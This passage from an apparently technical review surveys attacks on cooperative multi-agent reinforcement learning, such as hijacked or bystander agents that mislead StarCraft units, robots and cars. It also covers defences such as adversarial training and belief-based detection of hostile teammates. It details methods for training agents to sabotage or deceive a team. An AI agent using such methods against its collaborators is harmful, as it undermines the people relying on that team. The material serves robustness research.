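Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, developed this method for games with two opponents. They used four contests between simulated robots, including a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. The victims were strong players that had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that, and had no access to the victim's network. It received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

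In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the attacker stopped it 86% of the time without ever standing up. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues showed that the attack worked through what the runner saw by replacing the attacker's observed position with a typical starting position. With the blocker's position hidden this way, the runner won 99% of its contests with the attacker but lost 78% of those with an ordinary blocker.

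They also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force. In sumo and in the blocking game, both won less than 1% of contests, so nearly all of the attacker's success there came from what it had learned. In the penalty shootout they won as many as 30% to 50%, which suggests that some victims played badly against anything unfamiliar.

When the runner trained further against the attacker, the attacker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. A high win rate against a frozen policy is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would beat an opponent that can adapt. But adapting to one attacker gave the runner little protection against the next. A new attacker, trained after the updated runner was frozen again, won at least as often as the first had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

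Gleave and colleagues left out cooperative games because even the best policy in them may be exploitable. In a zero-sum game, a player at equilibrium is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent, so losing to a robot that is lying on the floor reveals a flaw. In a team, flawless agents may still lose when a member they depend on defects, so damage to the team doesn't by itself show that the honest agents are doing anything wrong.

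### One StarCraft unit with corrupted observations

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) applied the method to teams in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used QMIX to train a team of two Stalkers and three Zealots to fight an equal force on a SMAC map. Their attacker targets one of the Stalkers, so the malicious share is 20%. It can only alter what that Stalker observes, not choose its actions directly.

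In the first stage of the attack, an attacking policy learns which actions by the Stalker would lower the team reward most, while the other four agents follow their frozen policies. In the second stage, the attack changes the Stalker's observation at each step of the battle until the Stalker's own network selects the harmful action. This stage needs access to the network's parameters because it uses gradients to find the observation features that affect the network's choice.

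The observation has only 96 numbers, which makes the second stage harder than fooling an image classifier. Changing one number, such as the Stalker's health, tends to raise or lower the values of all actions together. Lin and colleagues therefore change two numbers at a time, choosing pairs that raise the value of the target action and lower the rest. They also penalise the attacking policy for choosing targets that the Stalker's network rates far below its preferred action, since these are hard to reach. This matters when the changes must be small. With the smallest fixed step size, the team won 2% of battles when the attack aimed for the action that the Stalker rated lowest, but more than 80% when it aimed for the trained attacking policy's choices.

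Before testing the complete attack, they let several rules control the Stalker directly, for 500 battles each:

| Rule that controls the Stalker | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy (clean team) | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Action with the lowest team value, according to QMIX | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Action with the lowest value, according to its own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
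| Trained attacker | 9.39 | 0% |
| Trained attacker with the penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

Corrupting only the observations did almost as much damage as direct control. The strongest version of this attack cut the reward by 10.62, from about 20 to 9.4. The team won none of its battles, compared with about 99% without the attack (the abstract gives 98.9% and the results give 99.8%). The changes to the observations had an average total size of 8.3, or less than 0.09 per number on a scale from −1 to 1.

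A Stalker that acted at random was enough to eliminate all but 3.4% of the team's wins, so most of the fall from nearly 100% to 0% didn't require a capable attacker. The paper has no baseline with the Stalker absent, but the two lowest-value rules come close to one. Under them, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden, and it was still alive when its team had lost. The team then earned a reward of about 10.5. Going by that figure, losing the Stalker's help accounts for roughly 9.5 of the 10.65 points of lost reward, and the further harm done by the trained attacker accounts for a little over 1 point.

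The trained attacker also began by hiding. When its team was almost defeated, it walked towards the enemy and usually died while backing away. It occasionally lured teammates along. The map pits five units against five equal ones, and the clean team wins by playing well, but four against five is apparently close to hopeless. So the experiment is better evidence that every member matters on this map than that one hostile agent can manipulate the other four. Lin and colleagues tested only this map and report no repeated training of the team.

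### Adversarial Minority Influence

An attacker trained only to reduce the team's return may learn just to abandon its teammates, which is easy, and never learn to mislead them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, therefore also reward the attacker for changing what its teammates do. They took the name from social psychology, where a minority sometimes sways a majority.

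Their attacker has less access than Lin and colleagues' attacker. It can't alter observations or choose which agent it controls, and it doesn't know the victims' networks or rewards. It sees the full state of the simulation during training, but only its own observations during the attack.

The bonus starts from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the attacker's current action a and a victim's next action v, it is

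I(a; v) = H(v) − H(v | a)

Here H is entropy, which is 0 when an outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Both terms take the current state and the victims' current actions as given. H(v), which Li and colleagues call minority influence, measures how varied the victim's next action is when the attacker's action is unknown. The other term, which they call majority influence, measures how uncertain the victim's action remains once the attacker's action is known.

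They keep H(v) and drop H(v | a). An attacker that maximised the whole expression would also try to make H(v | a) small, so that its own action predicted the victim's well. They argue that the easiest way to do this is for the attacker to fit its behaviour to the victims' and leave theirs unchanged, since the victims are frozen and the attacker is not. Minimising H(v | a) would also discourage any action after which a victim behaves erratically, although that confusion may be what hurts the team.

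A victim that can only attack or retreat shows the difference. If one action by the attacker always makes the victim attack, the other always makes it retreat, and the attacker uses both equally often, H(v) is 1 bit, H(v | a) is 0, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the victim chooses at random whatever the attacker does, H(v) and H(v | a) are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. The term that Li and colleagues keep, H(v), is 1 bit in both cases, so it rewards the attacker even when the attacker has no effect on the victim's choices.

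Confusion is still not the worst outcome for a team. The retained term can be rewritten as

H(v) = log(number of actions) − KL(p ‖ uniform)

where p is the distribution of the victim's next action. Making H(v) large means moving p towards a uniform distribution, in which the victim picks among its actions at random. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a specific bad action for each victim. Since the attacker can't look inside the victims' networks, a separate network learns to predict p from the state and everyone's current actions, averaged over what the attacker might do.

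A second reinforcement-learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, sees the full state and chooses a bad target action for each victim at every step. It earns the same task reward as the attacker but affects the game only through the attacker's bonus, so it has to learn to choose targets that lead to a collective failure and that the attacker can bring about. After training, the attacker works without the oracle.

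The attacker's combined reward is

r_AMI = r_α + λ Σᵢ dᵢ

where r_α is the damage done in the task, λ is the weight of the bonus, and dᵢ measures how close victim i comes to its target. When actions are discrete, dᵢ equals −2(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability that victim i takes its target action. It is −2 if the victim never does and 0 if it always does. With nine victims and λ = 0.1, raising every pᵢ from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.18 to the attacker's reward at that step.

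A worst attacker exists for r_α, but with the bonus added, the policy that maximises r_AMI may be a different one that does less damage in order to push victims towards their targets. Li and colleagues also offer proofs that the value functions of the attacker and the oracle converge in problems small enough to store every value in a table. The equation in the proofs averages over the next actions of the current policies instead of taking the best ones. As written, the proofs therefore show convergence to the value of those policies, not to the optimal value that the paper claims, so support for the bonus has to come from the experiments.

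### Twelve simulated tasks and ten robots

In simulation, Li and colleagues tested their attack on six SMAC maps and six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks. They trained the victims with MAPPO, always gave the attacker control of the first agent, and ran every experiment with five seeds. The competing attacks included the method of Gleave and colleagues, two later refinements of it, and an attack on observations that Li and colleagues adapted so that it could choose actions freely. Their own attack was the most effective in 10 of the 12 tasks.

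They then took the attack apart on one SMAC map and one task with a simulated running robot:

- Removing the targets, or putting the dropped majority term back, made the attack weaker on both tasks. On the running robot, the version with the majority term did worse than an attacker with no bonus at all.
- Ordinary mutual information as a bonus was often worse than no bonus, and the result deteriorated as its weight increased.
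- The best value of λ was 0.1 on the SMAC map and 1 on the running robot, and larger values reduced the damage.
- The choice of distance measure made little difference.

These results support the decision to drop the majority term and to set targets. They are much weaker evidence of how badly a hijacked agent can hurt a team, because the simulated results only compare the attacker's reward curves across attacks. Li and colleagues describe no baseline in which the agent is absent. If a team already loses most of its return when one agent is idle, most of each attack's success might come from the loss of that agent's help, and the ranking of the attacks would look the same.

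The clearest account of how the victims fail comes from a map where ten allied marines face eleven enemies. The attacker drew some of its teammates north while the rest advanced east, so the team reached the enemy in two groups. The first group met the whole enemy force and died while the others were still out of range. The survivors also spread their fire over many enemies instead of focusing on one at a time. The oracle's targets for the victims match both failures. At the start of the battle, the target for two victims was to go north, and later the targets for three victims were to shoot at different enemies.

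Marines that scatter their fire leave more enemies alive to shoot back. In an invented example, nine marines face nine enemies with nine points of health each, and each marine does one point of damage per step. If the marines all shoot at the same enemy, they kill one per step, and the enemies fire 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 shots before the last one dies. If each marine picks a different enemy, the marines do the same total damage, but all nine enemies survive until the ninth step and fire 81 shots.

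These observations come from selected battles, and the paper has no matching pictures of nine marines fighting without a tenth. The oracle's targets do suggest that the pattern is not accidental, since they change with the victim. They were consistent for the two victims that the attacker influenced most and more random for a third that hardly responded, as if any departure from the best action would do.

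Li and colleagues also tested the attacks outside simulation, on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. They trained all policies in simulation and kept them frozen on the real robots. They ran ten trials of each attack, and the attacker's reward was the distance between all the robots. Adversarial Minority Influence averaged 5.43 more reward than the best competing attack, and its lead over every competing attack was statistically significant.

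Under the competing attacks, the nine victims gathered as usual and the attacker drove away alone. Under the new attack, one victim left the group and joined the attacker. Luring that one victim nearly doubles the number of separated pairs, from 9 to 16 of the 45 pairs among all ten robots. Among the 36 pairs of victims, the number rises from 0 to 8. Scoring only the victims would therefore show that the competing attacks had hardly affected them.

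One attacker among ten robots or ten marines is a malicious share of 10%, half the share in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Neither paper tests how the damage changes as honest agents are added to the same task. In both, the number of agents the task needs determines the share. Comparing the papers wouldn't show this either, because the tasks differ in how much they depend on each agent.

### Attackers outside the team

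If the attacker was never part of the team, turning it malicious does not deprive the team of a helper. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains bystanders as attackers. In StarCraft these are units that belong to neither army, and on a simulated road they are other cars. They take no part in the victims' task and can influence it only through the shared environment, for instance by getting in the way. All other agents keep fixed policies, so the setup is the same as before, except that several attackers may train together.

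A bystander does not know the victims' rewards, so the attackers can't simply learn from the negated team reward. Peng and colleagues instead reward them for two common ways to fail, damage to the victims and delay in their task, and set the weights by hand. The attackers also can't see everything that happens, and learn only at the end of an episode whether the victims succeeded. A network with memory therefore estimates the reward at each step from what the attackers observe. If mₜ is its estimate at step t and G is the actual result of the episode, training minimises

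(G − Σₜ mₜ)²

so that the estimates add up to the right total. On a map with eight marines on each side, this cut the victims' win rate by about 80%, compared with 20% for a traditional step-by-step reward. With two attackers on that map, training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million.

Under attack, the victims' win rate fell from 100% to 4% in a duel between two marines, from 95% to 8% in the battle of eight against eight, and from 100% to 10% for a single large walker fighting 30 small enemies. The victims' own side had lost no members in any of these cases, so the whole fall is active harm if the unattacked battles also contained motionless bystanders. Otherwise, the presence of an unfamiliar unit could explain part of the fall. Similarly, some of the kickers that Gleave and colleagues tested lost many penalty shootouts to a goalkeeper that was lifeless or moved at random.

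The driving results are less clear. Peng and colleagues write that win rates fell to 10% or lower in every map and scenario, but they also report a 40% reduction at an intersection, which would leave a starting rate of 95% or more far above 10%. The intersection had three attackers, one victim and two other cars, and the highway had three attackers, three victims and two other cars, so the attackers were not a small minority in either. The attack generally became easier with more attackers and with harder tasks for the victims, which fits the idea that a team with little margin for error is easy to disrupt.

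### Attacking the agents that come to help

In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use an attack that changes which agents it controls. It overrides the action of one randomly chosen agent for a single step, then overrides the actions of the teammates most likely to help that agent for the next three steps. They argue that a team can learn to compensate for one misbehaving member, so a stronger attack should target the teammates that compensate.

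To find the helpers, the attack calculates how far the first override lowers the team value that QMIX estimates. It then calculates how each teammate's action values would have to change to offset the loss, and picks the teammates whose action preferences would shift most, measured by KL divergence. Another network predicts the next states of the battle so the attack can start when it is likely to lower the team value most. At every attacked step, the chosen agents take the actions with the lowest team value under QMIX. This requires access to the team's value network, but no attacker has to learn a policy by trial and error.

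Lee and colleagues tested teams trained with ordinary QMIX on six SMAC maps, with five seeds. The table gives the average win rate over all six maps and the results on three of them. The single-agent attackers in the third row come from earlier work that combines many different attackers, each targeting one agent at a time.

| Attack | Six maps | Eight marines a side | Mixed force with a healing unit | Three Stalkers against three Zealots |
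|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Random steps, agents and actions | 78.6% | 69.0% | 66.4% | 91.4% |
| Single-agent attackers | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
| Wolfpack | 39.4% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 84.4% |

On the map with eight marines, the attack strikes once per battle and overrides three helpers, for at most 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 corrupted actions. If a battle lasted 30 steps, the eight marines would take 240 actions, and the effective share would be about 4%. The win rate still fell by 86 percentage points. Choosing the attacked agents and steps at random, or choosing the helpers by distance alone, weakened the attack, so the timing and the choice of agents both contribute to the damage.

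Up to four of the eight marines (50%) misbehave at some point in the battle, and three of them do so at once. Reporting only the effective share would therefore make the attack look like a minor disturbance. Teams that had trained against the attack still won 93.4% of their battles on average, so the low win rates come from agents that had not trained against it.

Against the team of three Stalkers, the single-agent attackers did more damage than Wolfpack, cutting the win rate to 72.4% while Wolfpack left it at 84.4%. A team of three has few helpers for Wolfpack to target. An experimenter who tried only Wolfpack, because it did the most damage on average, would have underestimated how vulnerable this team was.

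## Malicious teammates present while the team learns, 2019 to 2026

Unlike a team with frozen policies, a team that is still learning can adapt to an attacker. Honest agents that have hostile teammates from the first episode may learn to work around them, learn to rely on nobody and so lose the benefits of teamwork, or never learn the task at all. Researchers have seen all three outcomes, mostly in experiments that included attackers in training to make teams more robust.

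### Treating every teammate as slightly hostile

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Shihui Li, Yi Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced M3DDPG, an extension of MADDPG. During training, each agent assumes that all its teammates will deviate a little from their chosen actions in whatever direction hurts that agent most, but no real attacker takes part.

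Finding the worst deviation exactly would take too much computation, so M3DDPG approximates the critic by a straight line around the current actions. If each teammate's action can move by at most ε, the value that an agent maximises is roughly

Q(a) − ε Σⱼ ‖∇ⱼ Q(a)‖

The sum runs over the teammates, and ‖∇ⱼ Q(a)‖ measures how steeply the value changes with teammate j's action. An agent is therefore penalized for depending on others. Suppose carrying a crate with a partner is worth 10 points but loses 20 per unit of deviation by the partner, while dragging it alone is worth 9 and loses only 2. With ε = 0.1, carrying is worth 8 and dragging 8.8, so the agent learns to drag alone. If the partner is honest, the agent earns 1 point less than it would by carrying.

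The penalty also grows with the size of the team. An agent that depends on nine teammates prepares for all nine to deviate at once, even if only one is ever faulty. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, argue that each agent in effect treats itself as the only productive one. If the task is too hard for one agent, each agent has hardly any success to learn from. M3DDPG did worst in all four of their tasks.

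That comparison is a little unfair to M3DDPG, because the tasks had discrete actions. A small deviation makes sense for the force on a joint but not for a choice between north and south. Li and colleagues, who also tested M3DDPG on discrete tasks, had to perturb the action probabilities instead. They found that with a large ε, M3DDPG could not converge in fully cooperative tasks.

### A fixed share of antagonists

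Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, put attackers into training. Their scheme, ARTS, keeps an honest policy and an antagonist policy for every position in the team. The antagonist earns the negative of the team's reward. Before each episode, ARTS fills a fixed share of the positions, chosen at random, with antagonists. Both sides learn at the same time, but only the antagonists can tell who is on which side.

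If four of eight agents are hostile, an honest agent could face any of 35 combinations of attackers. Training a separate team of attackers for each would be impractical, but ARTS needs only 16 policies in all.

The test world was a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines. Each of the four or eight agents had 50 steps to visit machines for four tasks and then reach the exit. Agents moved along conveyor belts and could share a position only at special hubs, so an antagonist could do harm just by standing in the way. Phan and colleagues trained teams with antagonists in 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the positions and repeated each setting 50 times. They measured the completion rate, the fraction of honest agents that finish.

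Training with antagonists did not always make the honest agents learn worse. With four agents, QMIX brought the completion rate close to 1 with either no antagonists or three. Independent learners, which each estimate the values of their own actions without a team value, also got close to 1 with three antagonists. Without antagonists they improved much more slowly, and in teams of eight none of them ever finished.

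A likely reason is that all honest agents learn from one shared reward. When six of the eight agents are hostile, that reward depends more directly on what each of the two honest agents does. The completion rate is also averaged over fewer agents, so a high rate when 75% are hostile doesn't mean that the whole factory gets more done.

Phan and colleagues then froze the policies and paired teams at random with antagonists, usually from other training runs. They drew 50 pairs for each combination and ran 100 episodes with each pair. Teams trained without antagonists never had a completion rate above 0.5 when at least three quarters of the positions were hostile. QMIX teams trained with 50% or 75% antagonists performed relatively well when antagonists outnumbered the other agents. Teams of eight independent learners trained with 75% antagonists had completion rates above 0.6 when at least half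 of the positions were hostile. But all teams of eight independent learners did rather poorly when fewer than half of the positions were hostile.

The antagonists tended to approach honest agents and block their paths, and the honest agents learned to avoid everyone. Avoiding everyone works in a factory full of attackers but is a hindrance when most of the other agents are cooperative.

Attackers that had learned alongside a team did more harm than agents acting at random. With the most effective attackers, an honest agent failed to finish 67% of the time with four agents and 71% with eight, averaged over several kinds of honest team. These figures overstate the damage because some of the teams performed poorly even without an attacker. The experiment also didn't test small minorities, since attackers made up at least a quarter of the agents whenever any were present.

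### Drawing the share at random

A designer using ARTS has to know roughly how many agents will turn hostile in order to choose the share of antagonists. RADAR, a 2021 method by Phan and colleagues, removes this choice by drawing the share at random from between 0 and 1. Each draw applies to a phase of ten episodes, and the antagonists' positions change from episode to episode. Honest agents and antagonists learn in alternate phases, so each side always learns against a fixed opponent.

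RADAR estimates the value of the honest side as the sum of the individual agents' values, and does the same separately for the antagonists. A sum works for any number of agents, whereas many critics need a fixed number of inputs. Most versions of RADAR clearly outperformed independent learners trained with the same random sampling.

As written, the sampling rule rounds the number of antagonists up, so a team of four gets one, two, three or four of them with equal probability. Antagonists therefore make up 62.5% of the team on average, a quarter of the phases have no honest agents, and the honest agents practically never train in a team without antagonists. The published code may round differently.

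Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in two factories, with four and 16 agents, and in two predator-prey games, with four and eight predators. Before training, they prepared 40 sets of unfamiliar agents. Ten sets were honest and filled half of the positions, and the other 30 were antagonists that filled a quarter, half or three quarters. They tested every method with the same sets and used its worst score as its worst-case performance. They trained each method 20 times, for 40,000 episodes each time.

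RADAR clearly had the best worst-case performance in three of the four tasks. In the game with four predators, three ordinary methods were competitive with it. But this was a fairly mild test, because the antagonists had not trained against the teams they attacked.

The ordinary methods had especially poor worst-case scores in the factory with 16 agents, even though a larger team has more agents available to take over a failed agent's work. The test fixed the share of antagonists rather than their number, so up to 12 could crowd the belts in that factory, compared with three in the small one.

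Training with half of the team hostile gave worse results on average than training without antagonists in the factory with four agents, but clearly better results in the factory with 16. Training with only one honest agent gave the fastest progress at first in both factories, but performance then gradually declined as the antagonists learned to stall that agent.

Better learning could not have prevented all of this damage, because an antagonist in the small factory can keep the others out by standing on the entry path, and then even a perfect policy fails.

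### Hidden types and updated beliefs

An agent that cannot tell which teammates are hostile has to treat them all alike. In the Bayesian model of Li and colleagues, the agent can learn which ones are hostile from what they do. Each agent has a hidden type, 0 if honest and 1 if hostile. The types are drawn at random at the start of an episode, and the attacker's actions replace those of the hostile agent until the episode ends.

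Write τ for the list of everyone's types, p(τ) for its prior probability, and J_τ(π, μ) for the return of the honest policy π against the attacker μ when the types are τ. An agent that sticks to the prior tries to maximise

Σ_τ p(τ) min over μ of J_τ(π, μ)

An agent that updates its beliefs replaces p(τ) with p(τ | H), the probability of the types given its history H. Game theorists call the approach that uses p(τ) ex ante and the one that uses p(τ | H) ex interim.

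Suppose two foragers play ten rounds. In each round, an agent can either go to a heavy item, which earns 3 points if its partner comes too and nothing otherwise, or collect a light item by itself for 1 point. An honest partner comes to the heavy item nine times out of ten, and a hostile one never does. The agent can see where its partner went, whichever item it chose.

Li and colleagues train with no attacker in half of the episodes and one randomly chosen attacker in the other half. In a team of two, each agent would be hostile in a quarter of the episodes, so an honest agent's initial belief that its partner is hostile is 0.25/0.75, or one third. At that belief, the heavy item is worth 2/3 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.8 points, so both kinds of agent go to it first. An agent that never revises its belief keeps going to it for all ten rounds.

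If the partner fails to come in the first round, Bayes' rule raises the belief that it is hostile to

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 5/6

The heavy item is now worth only 0.45 points, so the agent that updates switches to light food. If it later sees its partner at the heavy item, the belief drops to zero and it goes back. The average returns over ten rounds are:

| Rule | Honest partner | Hostile partner | Average under the prior |
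|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior, always go to the heavy item | 27.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Always collect light food | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Update the belief | 26.8 | 9.0 | 20.9 |

Updating loses 0.2 points when the partner is honest, because an honest partner sometimes fails to come, and gains 9 points when the partner is hostile.

The calculation relies on a correct model of how attackers behave. A cleverer attacker could stay away in the first round, come in the second while the agent is collecting light food, and never come again. The agent would then be certain that its partner is honest and would earn 1 point in ten rounds. An agent that learned its beliefs against a naive attacker can therefore do worse than one that never trusts its partner.

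Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the policy that uses updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst attacker as the one that keeps the prior. The proof requires a positive prior probability for every type and beliefs that converge to the truth. In a short battle, an attacker may do its damage before the beliefs converge. If it behaves normally until the decisive moment, the other agents have no evidence of the attack to learn from before then.

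### How EIR-MAPPO learns

The method that Li and colleagues built on this model is called EIR-MAPPO. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw the types from the prior and play an episode. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, turns each agent's history into a belief b about who is hostile, and the agent acts on both.
2. Train the belief network to predict the true types, which the simulator knows.
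3. Update the critic from the rewards and the actions that the agents actually carried out.
4. Update the honest policy and the attacker in opposite directions:
   ψ ← ψ + α (1 − τᵢ) Q ∇ log π(aᵢ | Hᵢ, bᵢ)
   φ ← φ − α′ τᵢ Q ∇ log μ(aᵢ | Hᵢ, τ)

Here ψ and φ are the parameters of the honest policy and the attacker, and Q is the critic's estimate of the return. The factor 1 − τᵢ switches off the honest update for a hijacked agent, so the honest policy does not learn from actions it did not choose. Learning from such mislabelled actions may have contributed to the damage in Zhao and colleagues' Atari experiment.

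The attacker learns in every round, while the honest agents learn only in every fifth or tenth, depending on the task. This gives the attacker time to adapt to their current policy. Li and colleagues gave the attacker more rounds rather than a higher learning rate because a higher rate could make training unstable. They prove convergence for an idealised version of this arrangement, but the proof assumes that a stable equilibrium exists and that learning settles into it from any starting point. They write that a guarantee without such restrictive assumptions is still an open problem.

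### Three tests with one attacker

Li and colleagues tested the method on a matrix game, a foraging task with four agents, and the StarCraft map where four units face three. In the matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds and have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. An honest agent that flips a coin succeeds half the time whatever its partner does, so it gets about 50 points. If its choices are predictable, an attacker can make it fail every time. The best policy against an attacker may therefore have to be random, which is rarely necessary in an honest team.

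With five seeds per method and each agent attacked in turn, they tried four kinds of attack:

- an attacker trained against the frozen team
- an agent that acts at random
- adversarial noise of three different strengths in one agent's observations
- an attacker transferred from a different algorithm

Averaged over these attacks, EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81% more reward than the other methods in the matrix game, 5.88% more in foraging and 25.45% more in StarCraft. Against the newly trained attackers, it came close to the maximum reward possible under attack in all three environments. It also matched an ideal version that was told the true types. Although it was never trained on noisy observations, it coped with them too, probably because they make an agent choose bad actions.

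In StarCraft, the attacker could not shoot its teammates but could still mislead them. An attacker that walked downwards drew two MADDPG agents out of the battle and left the last one to face three enemies. EAR-MAPPO, a version of MAPPO trained with attackers but without beliefs, learned to retreat when hurt but spread its fire over two enemies. When the attacker advanced as if to help, two damaged units fell back and left a weaker one exposed. EIR-MAPPO's weak units retreated while a healthy one shielded them, and the team concentrated its fire. The honest agents had learned different tactics, not just a general distrust of their teammates.

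Part of EIR-MAPPO's lead over ordinary MAPPO may come from practice with three useful units instead of four. EAR-MAPPO is the better comparison because it had the same practice, but it may not isolate the value of beliefs either. The published settings list a recurrent network only for the beliefs and a network without memory for the policies, so EIR-MAPPO apparently had a memory that EAR-MAPPO lacked.

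In the foraging example, updating has the highest average return under the prior, so an agent that had a memory and maximised this average over all ten rounds would learn to update on its own. Testing a version of EAR-MAPPO with a recurrent policy would show how much explicit beliefs add.

Li and colleagues allow at most one attacker per episode and describe allowing more as a straightforward extension. But with ten agents, there are 11 ways to assign types if at most one is an attacker, and 1,024 if any number can be. Several attackers could also back up each other's deceptions, which experiments with a single attacker cannot test.

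### Failures that move between agents

In *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints*, Mguni and colleagues (2025) model a switcher that chooses when a failure occurs and which agent it affects, within a limited budget. The faulty agent therefore need not stay the same for a whole episode.

The malicious share is a poor measure of such an adversary, because any agent may fail at some point. Suppose a team of four plays for 50 steps and the switcher can cause five failures. The effective share is 5 of 200 actions, or 2.5%. If success depends on one agent opening a gate at a particular step, five random failures have a 2.5% chance of hitting that action. A switcher that has learned the task would hit it every time, so training with random failures would rarely prepare a team for such a switcher.

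### A hidden coalition that overwrites the plan

In simulated training, the experimenter knows who the attacker is and can train it to do as much damage as possible. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, August 2026) considers a team that has to learn alongside an attacker it knows nothing about. In its model, the Byzantine team decision process, a central planner announces an action for every agent. A hidden coalition of agents, the same in every episode, sees the plan and overwrites its own members' actions. The planner sees the states and rewards, but not who belongs to the coalition or what its members did.

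The best return that the planner can guarantee follows from a simple recursion over the steps h of an episode:

V_h(s) = max over a of min over u of E[r + V_{h+1}(s′)]

Here a is the plan, u is the coalition's choice of actions, and the expectation is over the reward r and the next state s′. Sun and Wang prove that the planner needs neither memory nor randomness to achieve this guarantee. The result depends on the coalition seeing the plan before it acts. If the coalition can't see it, the planner may need randomness. For example, suppose two agents earn a point when their actions match. A traitor that sees the plan can always choose the other action, but if it can't see the plan, the planner can limit its success rate to one half by flipping a coin.

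They judge a learning method by its security regret. Let v* be the best return that any policy can guarantee, W the return that the current policy guarantees against the worst attack, and m its expected return against the attack that actually takes place. Then

v* − W = (v* − m) + (m − W)

Suppose v* is 10, the current policy guarantees only 4, and its return against the actual attacker is 9. The team's true shortfall from v* is 6 points, but only 1 is visible in its return. The other 5 are hidden because the attacker has not used its most damaging strategy. Security regret is the sum of the true shortfall over all episodes, and the response gap is the hidden part of that sum.

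No learning method can discover the gap from the team's experience alone. For example, the hostile agent might be able to lock one of two doors but leave both open throughout training. The team then earns 1 point whichever door it uses, so it can't learn from experience which one is safe. Sun and Wang prove a general version of this using two situations that produce identical observations. Any method accumulates an expected security regret of at least half a point per episode in at least one of them, even if it knows which agent is hostile.

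They also give a method whose expected security regret over K episodes is at most

114 H² S √(A K Λ) + (expected response gap)

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and Λ a logarithmic factor. If the attacker always does its worst, the gap is zero and the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The method never identifies the traitors. Their number doesn't appear in the bound on the learning cost either, although a larger coalition can lower v*.

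The guarantee is far from practical. With ten steps, ten states and two agents with two actions each, it would take more than 80 billion episodes for the first term to give a tighter limit than the obvious one of H points per episode. The method must also solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that this is possible in a reasonable amount of time. But the impossibility result also matters for the simulations, because training with a weak attacker can leave a team with good returns and an undetected weakness.

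### The cost when everyone is honest

A policy with the best guaranteed return can be a poor choice for an honest team. In the foraging example, always collecting light food guarantees 10 points, the most possible, but earns 17 points less with an honest partner than always going to the heavy item. Some of the experiments nevertheless report little or no cost in clean performance. Their clean tests differ, however:

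| Method | Team in the clean test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG, tested alongside RADAR | Half unfamiliar honest agents | Worst in all four tasks |
| ARTS | Half honest agents from ordinary training | Fewer completions in teams of eight |
| RADAR | Half unfamiliar honest agents | Slightly behind ordinary methods in three tasks, best in the 16-agent factory |
| RADAR | Its own honest agents, in the factories | Better than its version without antagonists with 16 agents, but not with four |
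| EIR-MAPPO | Its own honest agents | Equal to MAPPO |

The ARTS result does not separate two possible causes. Agents that keep away from everyone lose time when nobody is hostile, and agents from separate training runs may also have incompatible habits. To isolate the lasting harm, as the two-by-two test does, Phan and colleagues would have needed to test a full team of ARTS agents with no attackers or strangers.

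RADAR did include such a test, and in the large factory its agents did better than those trained without antagonists. This doesn't show that attackers generally help a team, because sixteen agents with a shared reward are hard to train, and the antagonists may have helped by leaving fewer honest agents to learn at once. The team trained without antagonists might have caught up with more training or a better method. Phan and colleagues accept that training with antagonists slightly reduces performance in the tests with unfamiliar partners.

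EIR-MAPPO has the strongest claim to improving robustness without reducing clean reward, but the way Li and colleagues chose their policies favours that result. During training, they saved a new version of the policy only if it was more robust and its clean reward had not fallen. This kept versions that had become more robust but worse at teamwork out of the final test. The rule is a sensible way to choose a policy for use, and the result shows that a policy can become more robust without losing clean reward. To show that training with attackers doesn't reduce clean performance, they would need to report the clean reward of every version, including the rejected ones.

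The StarCraft map may also hide a cost, because four honest units could become somewhat less coordinated and still beat three enemies.

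## Malicious messages in teams that learn to communicate, 2020 to 2026

An agent can sabotage its team through its messages alone if its teammates act on them. Agents that communicate during a task can mislead each other even after their policies are frozen, whereas peers in consensus learning exchange value estimates while they train. Most experiments on malicious messages attack frozen teams, but the earliest also let the honest agents learn again afterwards.

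### How a message enters a neighbour's policy

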